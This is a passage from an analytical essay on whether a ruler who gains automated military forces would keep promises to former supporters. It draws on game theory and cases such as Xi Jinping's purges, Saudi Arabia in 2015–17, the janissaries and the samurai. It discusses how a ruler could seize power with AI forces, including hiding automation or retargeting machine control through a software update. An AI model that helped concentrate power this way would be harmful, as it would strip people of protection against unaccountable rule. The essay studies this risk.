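Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested a different explanation, that people want to keep their own promises whatever others expect. Participants exchanged messages in pairs before learning which of them would decide whether to roll. The experimenter then gave some deciders a new partner, who was not told about the switch, and showed these deciders the messages their new partner had received from someone else. Partners who had received a promise had the same expectations whether or not they had been switched. But about three quarters of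 deciders rolled for a partner they had made a promise to, while little more than half rolled for a partner who had received a promise from someone else. Vanberg concluded that people have a preference for keeping promises for its own sake.

This would help former supporters if the ruler had made them the promise himself, because his sense of obligation would not depend on what they expected. It would help them much less after a change of ruler. A successor would be like the deciders with new partners. Those deciders knew that someone else had made the promise, and mostly did not treat it as binding.

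Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020) revisited Vanberg's result. Vanberg's participants talked to each other before they knew who would decide, so many of them exchanged promises. They may have felt bound by an agreement rather than by a one-sided promise like those in the earlier experiment. A ruler's bargain with his supporters is also an agreement, but the supporters have usually done their part already, which might strengthen his sense of obligation.

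Students might also behave well because they know the experimenter is watching. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun of Charness and Dufwenberg's game with a double-blind procedure, designed so that nobody else could link a choice to the person who made it. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals, so fear of an outside observer does not seem to explain them.

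The results were less encouraging in Ismayilov's version of the game, in which B wrote a message that A did not always receive. When the message arrived, 59% of those who had made a promise kept it, and 45% of those who had written something else also behaved well. When it did not arrive, the figures were 39% and 11%, so some people kept a promise that A never received, but most did not. Those who chose to make a promise may have been more cooperative to begin with, in which case the promise explains only part of the difference between the two groups.

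### Whether rulers resemble the people in these experiments

In all these experiments a substantial minority cheated, although the sums were small. B gave up $4 of a possible $14 by rolling. A ruler who keeps his promise might give up billions, or his control over a country. The experiments also tested each promise only once, whereas a ruler who has promised a lifelong pension can change his mind in any year.

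Rulers are also unlikely to be typical people. Suppose three quarters of people would keep a promise that went against their interests, but each of the rest is five times as likely to win a struggle for power. Only 38% of the winners would then be promise-keepers. If promise-breakers were also five times as likely to stay in power, the share would fall to 11%. These made-up numbers illustrate how competition can produce mostly faithless rulers from a mostly honest population.

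Selection could also favour people who seem trustworthy before they win power, since a known cheat would struggle to recruit the supporters that Myerson's leaders need. Some of these people may only be pretending. Someone who seized power with automated forces would need fewer allies, so he could succeed without being especially good at intrigue or at inspiring trust. He might be less ruthless than past dictators, who had to fight their way to power, but he would also have had less need to prove that he kept his promises.

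Power may change people after they get it. In a 2006 experiment, the psychologist Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some participants to recall having power over someone and others to recall someone having power over them. Each then drew a letter E on their forehead. Among those who had recalled having power, 33% drew it to read correctly from their own viewpoint, compared with 12% of the others. This suggests that power makes people less attentive to how things look to others, which would weaken guilt. But researchers have had mixed success repeating effects of this kind, and remembering power for a few minutes is very different from decades of absolute rule.

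### When a promise costs almost nothing

Even a ruler with very little conscience might keep a promise if it were cheap enough. AI could make an economy so productive that paying every former officer and official generously would take only a tiny part of its income. Mowshowitz similarly argues that if humans stayed in control of such an economy, a very small tax could keep everyone alive in great comfort, although those without capital would then depend on charity.

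The argument works only if each extra dollar matters less to a ruler as he gets richer. Suppose his satisfaction rises by one unit each time his wealth doubles. Paying pensions that take 10% of his wealth then lowers his satisfaction by about 0.15 units. If his wealth grows a hundredfold and the pensions stay the same, they take 0.1% of it and lower his satisfaction by about 0.0014 units, so roughly a hundredth of the goodwill is now enough to make him pay. If he valued every extra dollar equally, perhaps because he was in an arms race with another state, paying the pensions would lower his satisfaction as much as before.

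A promise of a fixed share does not become easier to keep as the ruler gets richer. In this example, he loses one full unit by giving up half of his wealth, however rich he is. Sharing power is harder still, because a council's veto over appointments or wars takes away as much of a ruler's control in a rich country as in a poor one. In the discussion of *On Owning Galaxies*, one commenter argued that the head of an AI company would probably settle for enormous wealth rather than risk prison by trying to seize power. Another replied that being a trillionaire is nothing compared with ruling over everything. Mowshowitz likewise expects that if a small group controlled advanced AI, it would probably share some of its wealth but try to keep control.

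Even a generous ruler might avoid giving his former supporters anything they could use against him. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* observes that proposals for sharing the wealth from AI differ mainly in how much control over capital they would give citizens. A monthly payment gives people something to live on, while a large block of shares could also finance newspapers, private guards or a rival to the ruler. A ruler worried about this would prefer the monthly payment, which he could stop at any time.

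Where property rights held, they preserved the fortunes of some of Europe's landed aristocrats but not their power. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* points out that the landed aristocracies owned most of the capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, yet lost their dominance within one or two centuries. One commenter noted that European nobles' descendants are still very rich on average. Others replied that this mostly describes the few families, many of them British, who had not lost everything through revolution or land reform.

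Abundance also makes it easier for a ruler to be cruel. If a slight preference for keeping his word is enough to make a very rich ruler pay, a slight dislike of the people he owes is enough to make him stop. A poor ruler might put up with officers he hated because he needed their work, but a ruler with machines to do that work could punish them and lose almost nothing. Promises that are cheap to keep therefore help supporters whom the ruler likes or hardly thinks about, but not those he resents or fears.

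### China's leadership norms

China's Communist Party developed rules for sharing and handing over power after Mao Zedong died in 1976, and a later leader broke several of them. Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues wanted to prevent another dictatorship like Mao's. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive five-year terms, but it set no such limit for the two more powerful posts, general secretary of the party and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The other rules were largely customs. Members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top body, divided policy areas among themselves, and from 2002 leaders aged 68 or over stepped down at the party congress, which is held every five years.

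Deng also had to persuade the old revolutionaries to make way for younger people. The party let them retire on full pay and keep many of their privileges, and from 1982 to 1992 some of the most senior sat on a Central Advisory Commission. They were not yet dispensable. In 1987 party elders helped force out the general secretary, Hu Yaobang, although he formally outranked them.

Scholars disagree about how strong these norms ever were. The political scientist Andrew Nathan argued in 2003 that increasingly rule-bound successions had made the regime more resilient. Joseph Fewsmith has since argued that the rules never became real institutions and that successions still depended on the balance of power. The history of the age limit supports Fewsmith. In 1997 Jiang Zemin used a limit of 70 to retire a rival, Qiao Shi, but stayed on himself at 71. Five years later the lower limit removed another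 rival, Li Ruihuan, who was 68. Jiang gave up the party leadership in 2002 but kept the chairmanship of the military commission until 2004. Hu Jintao, who handed over both posts to Xi Jinping in 2012, came closest to following all the rules.

Xi then weakened possible rivals and broke with earlier customs over about ten years:

| Period | Rivals' loss of power | Rule or custom broken |
|---|---|---|
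| 2012–14 | Investigators detain allies of Zhou Yongkang, the retired head of domestic security | The party investigates Zhou himself, although former Standing Committee members had been considered immune |
| 2014–16 | The party expels two retired vice-chairmen of the military commission, and Xi reorganizes the army's headquarters and regional commands | None of the main succession rules |
| 2017–18 | Sun Zhengcai, a possible successor, loses his post | Xi starts a second term without an obvious successor, and the legislature abolishes the presidential term limit |
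| 2022 | Premier Li Keqiang and another senior leader, Wang Yang, leave the leadership at 67 | Xi takes a third term as party leader at 69 |

The term limit and the age custom failed after Xi's rivals had lost much of their power to defend these rules. By the time the legislature voted to abolish the term limit in March 2018, by 2,958 votes to two, Xi had replaced many senior officers and officials. This fits both Boix and Svolik's theory and Svolik's account of why the rules had held under Jiang and Hu.

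The order of events is less clear for the immunity of retired leaders. Zhou had left office and lost his most important allies before the party turned on him, but other leaders and retired elders still had considerable influence in 2014. They either could not agree to protect him or did not want to. His prosecution then made it riskier for anyone else to oppose Xi, so breaking this custom was also one way Xi's rivals lost power. Some party members may also have welcomed a stronger leader because they blamed collective leadership for corruption and indecision.

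Xi has mostly kept to the material side of the bargain. Most retired leaders have kept their freedom and their comfortable living conditions, including some who could hardly threaten him. Hu Jintao, whom attendants led out of the closing session of the 2022 congress, appeared in public again that December at the ceremonies for Jiang's death. This is what one would expect from a secure ruler who can easily afford pensions but would lose much by sharing power. But Xi still relies on millions of officials who expect to retire one day, so his conduct does not show how he would treat retired leaders if he no longer needed those officials.

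Serving generals have fared worse than most retired politicians. In 2022 Xi appointed six officers to sit with him on the Central Military Commission. One of them, Li Shangfu, lost his post as defence minister in 2023. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, and Miao Hua, who had overseen political work in the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. Of the six, only Zhang Shengmin, who was in charge of military discipline, was still in place.

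Zhang Youxia's career shows that a ruler's favour can give little protection. His father had served alongside Xi's in the civil war, and in 2022 Xi kept Zhang on at 72, well past the usual retirement age. Xi later turned on him, but outsiders cannot tell whether the reason was corruption, disloyalty or a policy dispute, or whether Xi felt secure or threatened. China's armed forces still need commanders, so Xi cannot do without generals as a group. But he was able to remove almost the entire high command within a few years, because he always had other officers to promote and the remaining generals did not, or could not, act together to stop him.

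## Whether supporters would act before they become dispensable

Generals who expect machines to replace their soldiers in a few years still command those soldiers today. If they think the ruler will stop paying them once he no longer needs them, they have a reason to remove him now, or at least to keep him from acquiring the machines. A ruler who fears this might automate more slowly or not at all. Supporters could then protect themselves without relying on his reputation, the law or his conscience, but only if they see the change coming, agree on what to do and act in time.

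### Why a declining side attacks

Political scientists first worked out this logic for wars between states. War destroys lives and property, so there is usually some peaceful settlement that both sides would prefer. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argues that a state may still attack a rival that is growing stronger, because the rival cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength. The declining state may fear the terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion or think its rival especially greedy.

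In 1914, for example, German leaders worried about Russia's growing military power. Russia could have promised to restrain itself in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the First World War, though it made Germany more willing to risk war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that models of coups and civil wars share the same mechanism. Two sides divide a stream of income, neither can commit to what it will do later, and either can use force, which destroys some of the income. Bargaining is certain to fail if power shifts in a single period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting.

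Suppose again that a state yields revenue of 1 a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so all present and future revenue is worth 10 today. A coup attempt by the supporters has a 50% chance of success. Either way, it would permanently destroy a fifth of the revenue and the winner would keep the rest, so an attempt is worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to the supporters. If nothing changes, the ruler can keep them loyal by paying them 40% of revenue every year, which is also worth 4.

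Now suppose machines will make a coup less likely to succeed next year. To prevent one this year, the ruler has to pay his supporters more now to make up for what they will lose later, but he cannot pay them more than the whole revenue.

| Chance that a coup would succeed next year | Share of revenue the supporters need this year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | No coup |
| 45% | 76% | No coup |
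| 42% | 98% | No coup |
| 40% | 112% | Coup |
| 0% | 400% | Coup |

In this example, a ruler who reduced the supporters' chances by five percentage points a year would never face a coup. He would pay them 76% of revenue in the first year, slightly less each year until the payment reached 40% in the tenth, and then nothing. They would be no worse off overall than if they had received 40% forever, because they would get more of the money early. But a ruler who tried to make them powerless within a year would owe them four years' revenue at once.

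A ruler could also let his generals control some of the new drones. Fearon mentions that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. Sharing the drones could similarly give the generals less reason to act against the ruler, but he would depend on them more than if he controlled all the drones himself.

Powell discusses a related case in which two states bargain over territory that also affects their military strength. Small concessions never lead to war, but giving up a mountain pass might, because it changes the military balance all at once. For a ruler and his supporters, the capital's garrison might be like the pass. Supporters might let him automate supply depots and border posts for years and fight only when he tried to replace the garrison.

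Supporters can get the high payments in the example only if they are willing to threaten a coup now over losses that are years away. They also need to know how fast the ruler is automating.

### Power gained out of sight

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models what happens when supporters lack this knowledge. A ruler can use his position to take power from his supporters a little at a time, and they can threaten a coup to deter him. But they see only imperfect signs of what he is doing, and a coup is too dangerous to attempt over every suspicious appointment. Each step he gets away with makes him stronger, so a coup becomes less likely to succeed and the threat of one less convincing. If he survives long enough, what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship becomes an established one, like Stalin's in his later years.

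Military automation would give supporters especially ambiguous signs, because governments also buy machines to fight foreign enemies. Suppose supporters see a one-in-five chance that the ruler wants to stop depending on them. A ruler with that aim would certainly order a new drone brigade, while a ruler who was only worried about a neighbouring state would have a 50% chance of ordering one. When the supporters learn of the order, they should raise their estimate to one in three. That may still be too low for them to risk their lives.

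Officers can count the drones in a hangar, but they may not be able to tell whose orders the software puts first. A ruler could equip the whole army openly and later use a software update to change who controls the machines.

Secrecy would also save the ruler money. In the earlier example, a ruler who hid his plans for ten years would keep paying his supporters 40% of revenue during that time and then stop. This would cost him 2.6 in today's terms, compared with 4 if they knew his plans.

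But secrecy can provoke the attack a ruler wants to avoid. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) find that when other states can see whether a state is arming, the threat of attack deters it from a large and rapid build-up, and peace lasts. When they can't see, the state may be tempted to arm secretly, and the others may attack it without conclusive evidence. By the same reasoning, nervous generals might overthrow a ruler who was only preparing for a foreign war. Such a ruler would benefit from letting them inspect the machines.

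### Whether the rebels could trust one another

Supporters who see the danger must also consider what would happen after they removed the ruler. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models a ruling group whose members cannot commit to sparing one another. Members who together have more power than the rest can remove the rest, and those who remain divide the revenue in proportion to their power.

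If there are only two members, the stronger removes the weaker. Suppose there are three, with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The members with 3 and 4 could together remove the one with 5. But the member with 4 would then remove the one with 3, so the member with 3 refuses to take part. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay.

The Soviet Politburo shows that this fear can be well founded. It ordered the execution of 17 of the 40 people who joined it between 1919 and 1952. Some of those who died in the later purges had voted to execute their colleague Nikolai Bukharin.

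Acemoglu and colleagues treat each member's power as fixed. To apply their model to automation, one has to assume instead that the member with 5 units of power is a ruler whose power grows as he acquires machines. If his power reaches 8, he outweighs the other two combined and rules alone.

The other two might foresee this and still do nothing. The member with 3 receives a quarter of the revenue while all three remain. If he helps to remove the ruler, he will immediately lose his share to the member with 4, but if he waits, he will keep it until the ruler's power passes 7. The same distrust that first kept the group together now prevents the two weaker members from defending themselves.

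Adding a fourth member changes the outcome. With powers of 3, 4, 5 and 7.5, the three weaker members have 12 between them and can remove the strongest. They will then be safe from one another, because a group with powers of 3, 4 and 5 is stable. The strongest member could offer to join two of them against the third, but each of them gets a larger share without him. The member with 5, for instance, would receive 42% of the revenue in a group of 3, 4 and 5, but 30% in a group of 4, 5 and 7.5.

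To rule alone, a ruler with 7.5 would have to pass 12 before the others reacted. He might succeed if a large automated force became operational within weeks, or if the others did not realize that it obeyed only him. If he needed several years and they could follow his progress, they would remove him first.

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the fall of Lavrenty Beria in a similar way. After Stalin died in March 1953, Beria took charge of the police and the secret police, which made him the most powerful man in the Soviet Union. His colleagues had him arrested within four months, and he was dead by the end of the year.

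A ruler can also come to dominate a group without gaining any power. In another of their examples, the members have powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. This group is stable, and the strongest member cannot remove the others because their combined power is 22. But if any one of the others dies or loses his power, the strongest member outweighs the rest combined. Machines that replaced a single general's soldiers could have the same effect. Acemoglu and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate Soviet history, so their fit with that history does not show that Politburo members reasoned this way.

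Real supporters have further reasons to hesitate. Kaire (2024) argues that even powerful members of a regime may be unable to agree when or how to challenge a dictator because their interests conflict. Each may also hope that someone else will take the risk.

A failed coup can leave supporters worse off than if they had done nothing. In *The Rush to Personalize*, Timoneda and colleagues argue that a ruler who survives a coup attempt quickly concentrates power at his allies' expense. They use data on dictatorships in 114 countries from 1946 to 2010, and find no such effect after failed assassinations or the outbreak of civil wars, which come from outside the regime. Supporters who tried to stop automation by force and failed might therefore speed it up.

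### When dictators purge their officers

Rulers have often tried to weaken or dismiss their officers, and some officers have fought back. In 1971 Idi Amin, then Uganda's army commander, overthrew President Milton Obote, who had been trying to undermine him. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours they had seized the main government buildings and arrested Sharif and the new chief. But the Ottoman janissaries failed when they revolted against the sultan's new units in 1826.

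Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers purge their officers when a coup is unusually unlikely to succeed. Many scholars have assumed that rulers do this when the threat of a coup is high, but Sudduth argues that purging then would be reckless. Suppose a coup would have a 20% chance of success today, but the officers expect that chance to recover to 40%. The ruler can dismiss enough of them to keep it at 20%. The officers put up with this because a coup now would be no more likely to succeed than one later.

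To test the theory, Sudduth used news reports and histories of individual countries to record purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. Sudduth counted a purge when a ruler dismissed, replaced or demoted military officers or heads of the security forces for political reasons. Rulers carried out purges in 320 of about 3,200 leader-years, or one in ten.

Sudduth focused on rulers who had just taken power in a coup. A successful coup shows that the new ruler has enough armed people on his side, so few others dare to challenge him right away. In roughly their first three years, these rulers were less likely than others to fall to a coup, and in roughly their first six they were more likely to purge officers. Rulers who had come to power in other ways were most at risk of a coup at the start, when they purged least. The pattern remained when Sudduth excluded purges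 of people linked to the previous government, so revenge on the losing side does not explain it.

In Sudan, for example, Gaafar Nimeiry took power in a coup in 1969 and later dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major Hashem al-Atta, attempted his own coup, but other officers refused to join and Nimeiry had him executed.

Sudduth also compared each ruler's estimated risk of losing office in a coup with the usual risk in his country. The results imply that when this risk was one percentage point higher than usual, the odds of a purge reaching the highest ranks were about 9% lower. This finding is less certain than the one about new rulers because Sudduth had to estimate the risk from factors such as income and military spending.

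Sudduth criticizes Svolik's emphasis on secrecy because dictators often purge their rivals publicly. Saddam Hussein, for example, told an assembly of officers which of their colleagues he suspected of disloyalty. But a ruler can build strength in secret and then purge people openly once it is safe. Sudduth's data come largely from news reports, which would record the purge but probably miss the preparations.

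The officers in Sudduth's model tolerate a purge because they expect to regain their strength, but officers being replaced by machines would expect to keep getting weaker. In the model, supporters who expect this rebel immediately, even if the ruler has not dismissed anyone. Sudduth notes that a ruler might be able to buy them off, but not if the shift in power is large and rapid.

Supporters who understood what automation would do to them should therefore resist it more strongly than they would an ordinary purge. A ruler would be safest if he began automating just after winning or defeating a coup, when his supporters were least able to stop him.

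### Saudi Arabia, 2015–17

Between 2015 and 2017, King Salman of Saudi Arabia and his son took control of armed forces that had belonged to rival branches of the royal family. Prince Sultan had run the defence ministry from 1963 until he died in 2011, and Prince Nayef had run the interior ministry from 1975 until he died in 2012. Abdullah, who became king in 2005, had commanded the National Guard since the early 1960s. The Guard was separate from the regular army and existed partly to protect the family against a military coup. Because the forces were divided, no branch could easily dominate the others.

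Salman succeeded his half-brother Abdullah in January 2015. Abdullah's son Mutaib then headed the National Guard, and Nayef's son Mohammed bin Nayef ran the interior ministry, which had its own police and counter-terrorism forces. Salman had been defence minister since 2011 and gave that post to his own son, Mohammed bin Salman, who was 29.

| Date | What the king did | Major forces still under other branches |
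|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Makes Mohammed bin Salman defence minister | Interior ministry, National Guard |
| April 2015 | Replaces Crown Prince Muqrin with Mohammed bin Nayef and puts his own son second in line | Interior ministry, National Guard |
| June–July 2017 | Removes Mohammed bin Nayef as heir and interior minister, promotes his own son to crown prince, and moves domestic intelligence and counter-terrorism to a new agency under the king | National Guard |
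| November 2017 | Dismisses Mutaib | None |

On 4 November 2017, the king dismissed Mutaib and set up an anti-corruption committee under Mohammed bin Salman. That night the authorities began detaining princes, ministers and businessmen, including Mutaib, and held many of them in the Ritz-Carlton in Riyadh. They released Mutaib about three weeks later, reportedly after he agreed to pay more than $1 billion. In January 2018 the attorney general valued the settlements with all the detainees at more than $100 billion.

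Acemoglu and colleagues' model may explain the order of events. Suppose Mohammed bin Salman's defence ministry forces had a power of 5, Mutaib's National Guard 4 and Mohammed bin Nayef's interior ministry forces 3. While Mutaib and Mohammed bin Nayef both kept their posts, they could together outweigh Mohammed bin Salman by 7 to 5. Once his side had taken over the interior ministry's forces, it outweighed Mutaib by 8 to 4. Mutaib's best chance to resist was therefore before June 2017, when he had not yet lost anything and might still have hoped to keep his position.

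Mohammed bin Nayef had a good reason to wait. He was next in line to King Salman, who was 81, so he could expect to become king before long if nothing changed, and a coup would have put this at risk. He could see that his younger cousin was gaining power, but he may not have known when the king would move against him. According to press reports, officials summoned him to a palace in Mecca, took his phones and pressed him through the night until he agreed to step down. Saudi officials denied that anyone had forced him. Of the 34 princes on the council that approves successions, 31 reportedly supported the change.

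It is unclear whether either man could have resisted. The king had the legal right to dismiss them, and their officers might have refused to fight him. If so, their separate forces gave them much less power than outsiders assumed, and they had no real chance to act. They may also have discussed resisting and decided they would lose. It is also unclear whether Salman planned all these steps in 2015 or took each opportunity as it arose.

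The case also differs from automation because the king still needed the soldiers and police whose commanders he replaced. Each new commander needed time to win the obedience of his predecessor's officers, and rivals could have used that time to organize. A ruler who gained control of automated forces might be able to use them immediately, leaving rivals even less time to react.

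## What happened to soldiers whom new armies replaced

The Saudi king replaced the commanders of rival forces but kept the soldiers. Two nineteenth-century governments that wanted modern armies of drilled recruits each abolished a whole class of soldiers. In June 1826 the Ottoman sultan Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries, an infantry corps that had served his dynasty for centuries. Fifty years later, Japan's government stopped paying the samurai, the country's hereditary warriors, and gave them bonds instead.

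### The janissaries' hold over the sultans

The janissaries began as slave soldiers. Ottoman officials took boys from Christian families, converted them to Islam and trained them for a life in barracks, so they would be loyal only to the dynasty. This system broke down as wars became longer, and officials probably last recruited boys this way in the early 1700s. By the end of that century many janissaries lived as ordinary townsmen and worked in trades.

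The janissaries still drew state pay through tickets that people bought and sold as investments. About 114,000 people received janissary pay in 1811, but few of them fought. When the government wanted 30,000 of its salaried troops for a war with Russia in 1791, the janissaries said only 6,000 could go, and a report to the sultan warned that no more than 1,000 would reach the front. Each new sultan also paid them when he took the throne, in return for their oath of allegiance, according to TheCollector's *How the Janissaries Became the Most Powerful Force in Ottoman History*.

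Sultans kept paying the janissaries because the janissaries could remove them. The janissaries deposed and killed Osman II in 1622 and took part in deposing Mustafa II in 1703. Selim III, sultan from 1789, tried to escape his dependence on them by building a separate European-style army called the New Order. *New Order and Its Enemies* (Ustun, 2013) studies the opposition to it. In May 1807 fortress guards and janissaries overthrew Selim with the help of senior officials in his own government, had the leading reformers executed and ended the programme.

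Mahmud II became sultan the following year, and his grand vizier, or chief minister, soon tried to create another new force. In November 1808 the janissaries killed him and attacked the palace. Mahmud's warships shelled their positions, and 4,000 to 5,000 rebels died, but he still had to give up the new force. He kept his throne after having his brother, a former sultan, strangled, which left Mahmud the dynasty's only living male. According to Sunar (2022), in *Chasing Janissary Ghosts*, the janissaries then pressed him to father a son and hardly hid that they intended to replace him when the time came.

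### The destruction of the corps

Over the next 18 years, Mahmud weakened the janissaries and won over other troops, though historians disagree about whether he was planning to destroy the janissaries the whole time. The artillery had sided with the rebels in 1808, so he enlarged it and paid it better, and by 1826 its two corps had about 14,400 men on their rolls. He broke the power of provincial strongmen and moved capable janissary officers out of the corps, making allies of some. In November 1825 he appointed a chief religious authority who he thought would help him control the clergy.

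Mahmud had to make concessions along the way. In 1815 janissary officers killed a commander who had tried to discipline them, and Mahmud took no action. In 1821 he allowed some janissary officers into the imperial council, and the next year he gave in to their demands and removed his closest adviser, Halet Efendi.

In May 1826 Mahmud announced new units of musketeers, to be drawn from the janissaries. Each of the 51 companies in the capital would supply 150 men, who would receive regular pay and promotion on merit. This time he got the agreement in writing, with 209 signatures, about 140 of them from janissary officers. He may have wanted to reform the corps or to provoke it into a revolt he could crush, and either result would have suited him.

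Drill began on 12 June. On the night of 14 June, janissaries attacked the homes of officials who had backed the plan. The next day Mahmud sent more than 10,000 soldiers, religious students and armed residents against them. Perhaps 3,000 janissaries fought back. The artillery broke down the gate of their barracks, and the buildings caught fire. Sunar says their last stand lasted no more than an hour.

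Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The court historian Esad Efendi, whose job was to justify the government's actions, gave about 1,000, and the later historian Cevdet Pasha gave 5,000. Britain's ambassador first reported 6,000 executions, not counting people who died in the barracks, and later raised the death toll to 8,000. His embassy's chaplain began with a figure of 20,000 and eventually lowered it to 700 or 800. The government also expelled some 20,000 people from Istanbul, many of them porters and other labourers whom it suspected of sympathizing with the janissaries.

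Mahmud destroyed the janissaries before he had an army to replace them. His new musketeers had been drilling for three days, while the janissaries had recently done some of the fighting against rebels in Greece. When Russia attacked in 1828, his inexperienced new troops lost badly. He had been willing to lose the janissaries' help in foreign wars because he considered them a greater danger to his throne than Russia was.

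### How Mahmud treated those who gave in

The authorities at first promised to keep honouring the pay tickets. But when people came to collect, officials treated the tickets as proof that the holders were janissaries and persecuted them. Claimants soon stopped coming. The state also confiscated the regiments' funds and property in Istanbul, which Sunar discusses in a chapter of *Halcyon Days XII* (2025).

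Some senior janissary officers had helped abolish their own corps, and Mahmud rewarded them with honorary titles. In October 1826 the government uncovered a supposed plot to revive the corps. Investigators accused 29 people, and 18 were sentenced to death. The investigators found no evidence of a serious threat, but ministers decided that they could not trust the officers who had helped either, and Mahmud exiled those officers. After a provincial governor reported a second plot, Mahmud ordered the exiled officers' execution. An Ottoman historian put the number killed at 76, including two on their way to Mecca.

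These officers had done their part and then depended on the sultan's goodwill, as the coup partners of a ruler with an automated army would. Mahmud may have believed they were plotting. Sunar describes him as paranoid after what he had suffered in 1808, and says officials exaggerated the danger to please him. The grand vizier used torture and threats to get confessions. But Mahmud risked little by acting on such weak evidence, because the officers no longer had a corps to defend them.

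Agha Hüseyin Pasha, a former janissary commander who led the attack on the barracks, fared much better. Unlike the other officers, he was still useful to Mahmud, who put him in charge of the new army.

### The cost of the samurai

Japan's samurai made up about 5% of the population, or roughly 400,000 households. During more than two centuries of peace, they had mostly worked as officials for 250 to 300 regional lords, who paid them hereditary stipends in rice. In 1868, lower-ranking samurai from a few domains, mainly Satsuma and Chōshū, overthrew the shogun, the strongest of these lords, and set up a central government under the Meiji emperor.

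The new government abolished the domains in 1871 and took over their stipends. Yamada (2021), in *Making reform and stability compatible with each other*, puts these at more than 30% of yearly state spending. Basco and Tang (2023), in *The Samurai Bond*, give a quarter to a third, and Samurai Archives, citing a textbook by the historian Andrew Gordon, gives as much as half of revenue around 1873. Whichever figure is right, the government was spending a great deal on people whose military service it was about to replace. A law of 10 January 1873 required healthy men of every class to serve three years in the armed forces, according to TheCollector's *Why Did Japan Abolish the Samurai Class During the Meiji Restoration?*

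The government first asked samurai to give up their stipends voluntarily. From December 1873, those who received less than 100 koku of rice a year (a koku is about 180 litres) could exchange their stipends for six times the yearly amount, half in cash and half in bonds paying 8%. The government extended the offer to all samurai in 1874. Sakeda and Akita report in *The Samurai Disestablished* that 94,656 samurai accepted within three years.

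In 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory and paid only in bonds. Samurai had to keep the bonds for at least five years, and the government had up to thirty years to repay them. Basco and Tang reproduce the full scale for hereditary stipends, from which one can work out how much yearly income each group lost:

| Yearly stipend (yen) | Value of bond, in years of stipend | Interest on bond | Loss of yearly income |
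|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 or more | 5 | 5% | 75% |
| 10,000–20,000 | 6.5 | 5% | 67.5% |
| 1,000–2,000 | 7.5 | 5% | 62.5% |
| 500–600 | 8.75 | 6% | 47.5% |
| 100–150 | 11 | 6% | 34% |
| 25–30 | 13.5 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Below 25 | 14 | 7% | 2% |

Before inflation, the poorest samurai lost almost nothing when the government exchanged their stipends for bonds. A stipend of 20 yen a year became a 280-yen bond that paid 19.6 yen a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the stipend would be worth 200 yen if it lasted forever, and the bond would be worth about 218 yen if the government repaid it after 14 years. But many stipends were already very small, and Yamada says that most households could not live on the interest. A sharp rise in prices soon after the exchange also reduced what the interest could buy.

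The compulsory terms were more generous to poor samurai than the voluntary ones. A samurai with a stipend of 20 yen would have received 120 yen in cash and bonds by volunteering, less than half of what he got by waiting. Cash was more useful than bonds for starting a farm or a shop, but those who cooperated early do not seem to have gained much.

### The Satsuma Rebellion

Before announcing the compulsory exchange, the government strengthened its army in case of revolt. Four major revolts followed within a year. In the largest, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877, more than 30,000 former samurai fought under Saigō Takamori, who had helped lead the revolution of 1868 and later left the government. The government's army, made up largely of conscripts, defeated them by September.

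Satsuma's samurai may have rebelled despite unusually good terms. Kagoshima prefecture, which included most of the old domain, received about 8.5 million of the 9.2 million yen issued in a special class of bonds. These bonds probably paid 10%. Basco and Tang's table lists the rate as 1%, which is probably a mistranslation of a Japanese term for one tenth. The government may have offered these terms to appease a dangerous region, or for another reason, such as compensating people who had bought their stipends.

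Most samurai took no part in any of the revolts. Yamada attributes this partly to their old divisions, since men from different domains had little experience of acting together. The government had also given the people most capable of leading a revolt something to lose. It let the former lords keep their private property and gave them pensions and noble titles, and many were glad to be rid of their domains' debts. About 30% of former samurai found work in the new state, where they initially held nearly 80% of public posts. Yamada notes that the government kept the army out of this scheme, so former samurai got work without regaining control of its soldiers.

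### Why one group was killed and the other bought out

The janissaries' power to revolt had protected their pay for two centuries, but it also gave Mahmud a reason to kill them. They lived in the capital and had helped to depose his cousin Selim. If he had paid them to disband, they could have taken the money and still risen against him. They had no reason to trust his promises either, and the fate of the officers who cooperated later confirmed this. Once he was strong enough, striking first was safer for him than bargaining. Most samurai, by contrast, lived far from Tokyo and could not have unseated the government by themselves, so although they were dangerous enough to be worth paying, the government did not have to destroy them.

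The size of each group also affected how rulers treated it. A few thousand janissary fighters gathered in one place, where artillery could reach them. Japan's government could hardly have killed or exiled the samurai, who made up 5% of the population and most of its own officials.

Cost does not explain the difference well. Including the earlier voluntary exchanges, Japan issued or paid out about 210 million yen, nearly half of one year's national income. It could afford this because it paid mostly in bonds and spread the cost over decades. By Basco and Tang's figures, the government's yearly payments fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after the exchange, though earlier cuts account for part of the fall. Mahmud could have tried to buy back pay tickets gradually in a similar way, but he made it dangerous to present one.

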